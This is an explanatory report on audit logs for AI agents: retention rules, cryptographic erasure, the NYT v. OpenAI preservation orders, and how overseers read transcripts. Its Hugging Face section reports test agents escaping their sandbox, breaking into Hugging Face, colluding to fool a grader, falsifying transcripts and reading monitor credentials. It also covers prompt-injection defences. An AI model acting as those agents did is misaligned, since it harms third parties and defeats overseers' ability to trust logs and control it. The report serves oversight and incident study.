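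Suppose that two months later, the patient asks the hospital to erase the log entries from the MRI session. If the agent is a high-risk system, the hospital can refuse to erase the entries the AI Act requires. It would have a weaker case for keeping the full copy of the medical record in entry 4, because a reference to the record would probably satisfy the Act. Erasing that copy wouldn't remove the original record, which national law usually requires hospitals to keep for years.

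After six months the hospital needs another reason to keep the entries. A written estimate of how long its incidents take to be discovered, calculated as above but with the hospital's own figures, would be more convincing to a privacy regulator than "we might need them one day", which is unlikely to be enough.

### What AI providers keep

If the hospital's agent uses a rented model, the model's provider may have its own copy of the prompts and answers. Providers keep this text mainly to detect misuse.

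OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of its API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or keeping them is reasonably necessary to prevent harm, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for ordinary API traffic. Google's retention period depends on how the customer reaches the model. As of February 2026, the Gemini API kept text for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, Google may log suspicious-looking prompts to ordinary Gemini models and keeps those logs for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

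| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days; approved customers can choose zero data retention |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days; zero data retention by agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days; some customers can temporarily use zero data retention with Fable |
| Gemini API | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Gemini models | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only |
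| Google Cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI models classed as "Advanced AI" | Up to 30 days, unless the model's provider approves an exemption |

These periods are shorter than the AI Act's six-month minimum, so the hospital can't rely on its provider's copy. With zero data retention, the provider may not have a copy.

Consumer chatbots have different retention terms. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted Claude chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified text for up to five years if the user has allowed training on their chats.

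Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's setting. Some of its services store a customer's work until the customer deletes it, and caches can hold encrypted data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models after giving written notice.

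On Google Cloud, customers have to switch off several features themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models cache data for up to 24 hours by default. If an agent uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the queries for up to three days, and the customer can't prevent this.

Developers can also create a second log without realising it. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging for the developer's own use is on by default for billing-enabled Gemini API projects created on or after 26 October 2026. A hospital that deletes its own log after a year should check whether its vendor has left this setting on.

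### The dispute over zero retention

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. If the provider discards each request after answering it, its software can't detect the pattern.

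In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed about the problem but said it could solve it without keeping customers' data. In OpenAI's new system, automated checks compare requests stored on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

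Anthropic has since announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and alerts will go to their own staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

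Both systems suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its credentials. They are less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer controls the stored evidence. They also give the hospital one more store of sensitive text to protect.

### Keeping different data for different periods

The operator can set different retention periods, deleting most full text quickly, keeping metadata longer, and keeping the text of suspicious cases longest.

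Under its terms, for example, Anthropic deletes ordinary API text within 30 days, but if its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. The scores reveal much less than the text, so it makes sense to keep them longer.

In the invented example, the operator could keep all metadata for a year but full text for only 30 days. Suppose software also flags one entry in a thousand, and the operator keeps the text of those for seven years. That adds about 2.6 million entries to the 30 million with recent text, compared with 365 million if it kept all text for a year. If the software flagged the first entry in 80% of incidents, the text would still exist when needed in

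0.80 + 0.20 × 0.39 = 88%

of them. The operator would get most of the benefit while exposing about a tenth as much text.

The 80% is the weak point because software is worst at flagging problems that nobody expected, and those often take longest to surface. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged text for a year would help the operator discover what the software misses. A false alarm also means that the operator keeps an innocent person's text for the longest period.

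For the hospital, the date the retention period starts matters as much as its length. If the agent books a scan three months ahead and the hospital deletes text 30 days after it is written, the explanation for the booking will be gone before the patient arrives. The hospital should count the 30 days from the scan. It would also be sensible to keep entry 6 with the metadata, since an approval takes up little space and may be the most important evidence in a claim years later.

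### Erasing an entry without breaking the log

Deleting text from an append-only log seems impossible, because the hashes depend on it. The solution is to keep the text out of the log from the beginning and record only a commitment to it, which is a value that fixes the text without revealing it:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the text, such as the medical record in entry 4, and r is a long random number called a salt. The log contains c, while m and r are in a separate store. To erase the record, the hospital:

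1. checks that no hold applies
2. deletes m and r from the store, including backups and exported copies
3. adds a new entry stating which text it erased, when, why and on whose authority.

All the hash chains, tree heads and inclusion proofs remain valid, because they depend only on c. If the regulator copied m and r before the deletion, it can still prove what the record contained.

The third step matters because an operator could use a privacy rule as an excuse to destroy evidence. If the hospital erased the text of one session two days after a complaint, five months ahead of schedule, the new entry would make the timing obvious. Requiring approval from someone outside the department would make such an erasure harder.

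The salt must be secret. If the log contained an unsalted hash of a seven-digit patient number, a thief computing a million hashes a second could try all ten million possible numbers in ten seconds. With a secret 256-bit salt, the thief would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Password databases often store the salt beside the hash, where it still stops an attacker from using one prepared list against every user. That would not protect the hospital's log, because a thief who could see the salt could try ten million numbers with it. The hospital therefore has to keep the salt outside the log and delete it together with the text. It also needs a new salt for each entry, so that two entries about the same patient don't contain the same value.

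Metadata needs separate treatment because erasing the text leaves the token T-88 and the times of the patient's visits, which could still identify the patient. One option is to divide the log into monthly sections and delete each section when its period ends, keeping only its last tree head. This is simple and leaves very little behind, but it can't satisfy one patient's erasure request without deleting everyone else's entries for that month. Putting the token behind its own commitment would solve that but make routine searches slower.

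Storage that blocks deletions can also prevent erasures the hospital needs to make. If the hospital locks the text of its entries for seven years, it can't delete one patient's text after six months. It should lock only the commitments for that long, and lock the text for no longer than the text's retention period.

### The European Data Protection Board on hashes

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published the final version of its Guidelines 02/2025, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. They differ little from the April 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, but the Board says their protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. A hospital's append-only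 log raises much the same problem as a blockchain.

The Board treats even a salted hash of personal data as personal data, so the GDPR still applies. It generally considers a plain hash inadequate protection on a public blockchain. Once the organisation deletes the secret salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the hash function is still secure and the secret has not leaked.

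The Board's advice on hashes isn't entirely consistent. In one passage, it accepts a keyed hash as proof that data existed, if the data itself is stored elsewhere. In another, it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in clear, encrypted or hashed form, because erasing it later is difficult. The safest reading is that the log may contain proofs, but the organisation must be able to make them meaningless on request. An organisation that didn't plan for this might have to delete the whole chain, because the Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

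It is most favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, from which even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the text. But such a commitment must be consistent with every possible text, so someone with enough computing power could open it to a different one. A hospital might then turn "no answer" into "approved". No commitment can fully rule out both recovery of the text and a false opening. For an audit log, a salted hash seems the better compromise, because it makes a false opening practically impossible and still hides the text well once the salt is deleted.

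Under the guidelines, a public key is also personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. The retention rules then apply to the key and to whatever its owner signed. If the clinician signs entry 6, the hospital must justify keeping that signature as well as the patient's details.

Correcting an entry is easier than erasing it. In some cases the Board would accept a later entry that cancels the earlier one, even though the mistake stays visible. This is better for an overseer than a silent edit.

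### Objections to destroying the key

Crypto-erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. It is useful when the data is already in backups or locked storage that the hospital can't edit.

Its main weakness is that nobody can prove a key is gone. A signed entry can show that the hospital ordered the key destroyed, but not that no administrator kept a copy. Backups can also preserve a key without anyone intending it. If the hospital stores each patient's key encrypted under a master key, an old backup of the patient's key can make the whole history readable again for as long as the master key exists. The erasure is complete only when the last such backup expires.

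Splitting the key among several holders further complicates erasure. If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, the entries remain recoverable after the hospital destroys its own share, so a second holder must destroy theirs too.

Encryption may also fail later. The European Data Protection Board warns that destroying a key protects the data only until someone breaks the encryption, and that even good encryption will eventually become obsolete if the data is kept forever. A thief who copied the encrypted log could then read it. The risk is greater if the hospital encrypted the patient's key with an older public-key method, because breaking that method would expose the key even if the symmetric encryption of the text remained secure.

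Readable copies may also survive in a search index or a developer's sample. The hospital should therefore delete the encrypted text too wherever it can, and treat crypto-erasure as protection for the copies it can't reach.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute over AI logs began with a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Other news organisations later brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

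In January 2025 the news organisations told the court that OpenAI might be deleting such evidence. At a conference on 22 January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. The news organisations tried again that spring. A court document quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times accuses OpenAI of destruction of output log data* (2025) shows that Wang was dissatisfied with OpenAI's replies, which did not say whether it had taken or would take steps to preserve and separate the data.

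On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate", until further notice, all output log data that it would otherwise delete. This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. The next day OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang refused on 16 May. Her order in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York) describes the news organisations' allegation that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of the logs from ChatGPT's Free, Pro and Plus plans since the day the Times sued.

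At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On 3 June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and said there was no evidence to justify it.

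Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). If so, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the court needed every deleted chat. A random sample taken before deletion would have removed the bias while exposing far fewer people.

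The parties later agreed to end the continuing duty, and Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion for chats from 26 September onwards. It still required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved, as well as data from certain accounts that the news organisations identified. OpenAI could therefore still have a chat that a user deleted in June 2025, even after the order ended.

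The parties also disagreed about which logs the news organisations could examine. The news organisations first asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all the chats had nothing to do with the case.

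Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges relied on several protections: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the chats. They also considered that chats without copied articles were relevant, because these could help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair. The news organisations then sought penalties over the chats OpenAI had deleted after the lawsuit began.

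A sample of 20 million chats is large enough for most purposes. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one chat in a million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. But removing names does not make the chats anonymous. Most of the chats that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025 were probably too recent to be in the sample, so preserving them reduced their users' privacy without adding much to the evidence examined.

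Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) treats the orders as a sign of how courts will handle AI data. Promising users deletion doesn't prevent such an order, but an operator can prepare for one by building a hold that covers particular accounts, dates or a random sample. In January 2025 Wang asked OpenAI for a way to separate or anonymise the data, and she imposed the broad order only after months without a satisfactory answer.

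## Reading millions of entries without being misled

An overseer with a complete log can still miss the important entry among millions, or find it and misunderstand it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for studying both problems because the two companies and an outside evaluator worked from logs of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

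### What Hugging Face learned from its logs

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records. A combination of these signals exposed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, grouped into 6,280 clusters.

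Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. A hospital should do the same even if its logs never contain attack code, because privacy rules may stop it from sending patients' records to a new provider during an investigation.

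The server records showed what the intruder did, but not its identity or goal. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. That information was in OpenAI's transcripts.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine those transcripts. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' reasoning. It also draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another through a channel OpenAI had not intended. About 1,200 agents used this channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

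The transcripts showed that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding one another (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A model's written reasoning can be misleading, but here the agents' messages and actions supported it.

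Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, some ended early, and agents also communicated in places that the message data didn't cover. To measure the gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Any overseer with two sets of records can run the same test with little effort.

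The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that METR could check the estimates. Neither step would have been necessary if the software had recorded the time of each action.

### Comparing transcripts with other records

METR found that agents tried to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

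OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with this. The company says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet METR's transcripts came from OpenAI. Perhaps the monitors read a different copy, or OpenAI was describing different runs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the inquiry's scope. Until someone explains the difference, overseers should assume that a transcript can be wrong, even when the operator provides it in good faith.

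The first precaution is to keep the logger out of the agent's reach. The second is to compare the transcript with records from systems that the agent didn't control. This is how OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same incident, without having to rely on what an agent had written about itself. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation.

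In the hospital, for example, a reviewer could check an approval in the transcript against the clinician's own software, and check the scan against the booking system's log.

The second record can also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the agents' message data on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to the server that they could feasibly have edited it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much, but couldn't rule it out. Regular automatic copies to storage the agents couldn't reach would have given METR earlier versions to check the data against.

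### The warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour weeks before the break-in. Its report describes four occasions on which staff or software noticed something:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
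| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between the last two rows. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was affected.

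Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasise the first two warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue.

By OpenAI's account, responders in July quickly dealt with the outage as a security hole and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. But this didn't address the agents' habit of looking for ways to communicate, and by 8 July they had found another. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. One of its teams had seen agents using such a board in May, but the leaders evidently hadn't been told.

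The agents' reasoning would have made their intentions much clearer. It was in the logs, and METR later found it very explicit, but nobody was reading it at the time. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of the software finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building software to end a test when nobody answers, and writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop.

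OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the claim covers only the incident the company has studied most closely, and OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitoring raises false alarms. The rule about pausing may matter more, because in June the alert worked and responders traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A rule to pause the test unless someone could show that the alert was false might have changed that decision, while a better alarm would not have.

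A log gives no oversight if nobody acts on it, and neither does an alert for missing entries if it goes to someone without the authority to stop the agent. If the hospital's log shows on a Saturday night that the agent is booking scans without approval, somebody on duty must be able to switch it off. After an intrusion spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

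Alerts also need a route that the agent can't interfere with. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, as The Next Web points out.

### How many transcripts to read

METR's transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens has about 1.5 million words and takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

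An overseer can read a random sample instead. Suppose a fraction p of all transcripts contains a certain problem. A transcript chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Transcripts read | Problem in 1 in 100 | Problem in 1 in 1,000 | Problem in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
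| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, an overseer must read about 3/p transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs in a fraction p of them. If they read 3,000 transcripts and don't find the problem, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 has it. In METR's test with 100 messages, even a perfect result would have shown, with the same confidence, only that less than about 3% were missing.

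The accuracy of a sample hardly depends on the size of the whole log, so sampling is very useful for a large operator. But it is a poor way to find a single event. If the hospital's agent makes 50,000 bookings and one of them is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of including it. A program should check every entry for anything a simple rule can detect, such as a booking without an approval, and people should focus their reading on questions that need judgement.

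The formula holds only if the reader recognises the problem every time they see it. If they notice it only half the time, p is effectively halved, and reading 3,000 transcripts gives a 78% chance of catching it instead of 95%.

It also assumes a random sample. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts was not random, because OpenAI had assembled it by searching for known signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds mostly what the searcher already expects, though it is a sensible way to start. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main channel, and METR substantially revised its report. A regulator should draw its own sample, but only after the hospital has sent a tree head covering the entries, so that the hospital can't alter the chosen transcripts without detection.

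An overseer can save a lot of work by reading more transcripts from the riskiest group. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If the misbehaving agents were distributed in the same way, a transcript from this group would be about four times as likely to show misbehaviour as one chosen from the whole test. Reading about 700 transcripts from the group would then be as likely to uncover misbehaviour as reading 3,000 from the whole test. The overseer should still read some transcripts from the other tasks, since the next problem may well be there.

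### Letting language models sort the transcripts

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can. In triage, a model scores each transcript against a written description of what to look for, and people read the highest-scoring ones.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed subagents, to find the passages worth reading. Over the six days, the agents used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Their reports were also hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

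Some of the mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An automated search for falsified transcripts missed several that METR found in other ways, so the 7% figure is probably too low. Results also depended on the wording of the question. One kind of behaviour appeared in about half of the agents when METR defined it loosely, and in about a fifth when the definition was stricter.

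The language-model judges in Du and Chen's tests, described earlier, blamed someone even when nobody was at fault. Picking out suspicious transcripts is easier than deciding who caused an accident, so those results don't apply directly here. They are still a reason to have people make the final judgement.

Even a good model produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose an operator has a million transcripts and one in 1,000 has a problem. An invented model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

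| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts with the problem | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 without it | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about 8% of the flagged transcripts have the problem. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. Raising the threshold would reduce the work but miss more problems.

Finding out what the model misses is harder still. About one in 10,000 of the transcripts it didn't flag has the problem, so a person would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. A quicker method is to add transcripts with known problems and count how many the model catches. Adding 100 would give a useful estimate of the share it catches, though only for the kinds of problem that somebody thought to include. The overseer should record the test transcripts in a separate, sealed list so that nobody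 later mistakes them for real events.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check, because models from different companies are less likely to share a blind spot or a reason to cover something up.

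METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have made few of these errors. It also says an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right, which suggests using models to decide what people read first but not to close a case.

### Text that misleads the model reading it

Text in a log can mislead a model that reads it, as in the earlier example of a referral letter with a false claim of approval.

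This can happen even if nobody intends it. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. An agent's reasoning is in effect a long argument for what it did, and a model that reads a million words of it and nothing else may come to accept that argument.

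Logs can also contain material designed to mislead. OpenAI found that its models sometimes produced output meant to deceive the automatic grader, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity. Neither case shows that planted text fooled an overseer's model.

One published defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can always distinguish it from its instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues (2024) reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. But an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adapted attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Marking the text is worth doing because it takes little effort, but an overseer shouldn't depend on it.

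Limiting what a misled model can do is more dependable. For the hospital's log, this could mean four restrictions:

- The model that reads transcripts has no tools. It can't send messages, change entries or open other patients' records.
- It answers in a fixed form, such as a severity score and the numbers of the entries that support it. A program then checks that those entries exist and are of the right type.
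- Facts that matter come from fields written by trusted software, not from free text. Whatever the referral letter claims, the program looks for a signed approval in entry 6.
- The model can raise a transcript's priority but can't remove it from the random sample that people read.

The last restriction protects against text that persuades the model that nothing is wrong. Planted text could still set off false alarms and waste reviewers' time, but the reviewers would see the text and could investigate its source.

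### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders can use these methods only if the operator gives them access to the transcripts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators work inside their companies, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic went first, in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

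In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is better than if the omissions were unmarked, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

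OpenAI named four evaluators in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

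METR's task at OpenAI is the closest to reading logs. It will sample transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying METR will set its own priorities within that run.

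Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the outline of another arrangement:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
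| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
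| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the public learns about the limits | Whether conclusions depend on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect on the conclusions |

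Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The dates in OpenAI's report support this.

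The scope of an inquiry can matter as much as redaction. For METR's investigation in the summer, OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right to the logs would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

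Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest of these terms to defend. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. An evaluator who found similar behaviour under Transluce's terms could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not publish it.

European law may not fill this gap. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's research model never did. In the United States, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing the full logs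 would expose credentials and personal data along with the misconduct, so giving a regulator the complete logs and the public a redacted version would be safer.

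## What logging failures in finance and healthcare show

Brokers and hospitals have been legally required to keep records of their systems for much longer than AI operators have, and courts and regulators have described many of their logging failures in detail. Most of these failures happened because someone collected too much data, configured something incorrectly or never looked at the logs, and few were cryptographic.

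### Two standing rules

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of brokers and dealers. From 1997 it required firms that kept these records electronically to use write-once storage, which prevents edits and deletions. Firms complained that they had to run separate archives just to comply, so in October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow ordinary storage if the system can recreate the original record and keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable.

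Rule 17a-4's audit-trail alternative protects records well against careless staff but less well against the firm itself, which runs the system that writes the history. The rule doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness. An AI operator that takes the rule as its model should choose the write-once option or add an outside witness to the audit trail.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. Its "audit controls" standard requires them to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. A separate provision requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs.

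| | SEC Rule 17a-4 | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Listed business records, including messages about the business | Activity in systems with health information, without a list of fields |
| Protection against changes | Write-once storage or a full history of changes | No particular method |
| How long to keep it | Three or six years for most records | No period specifically for access logs |
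| Who has to read it | Left to separate rules on supervision | The organisation, regularly |

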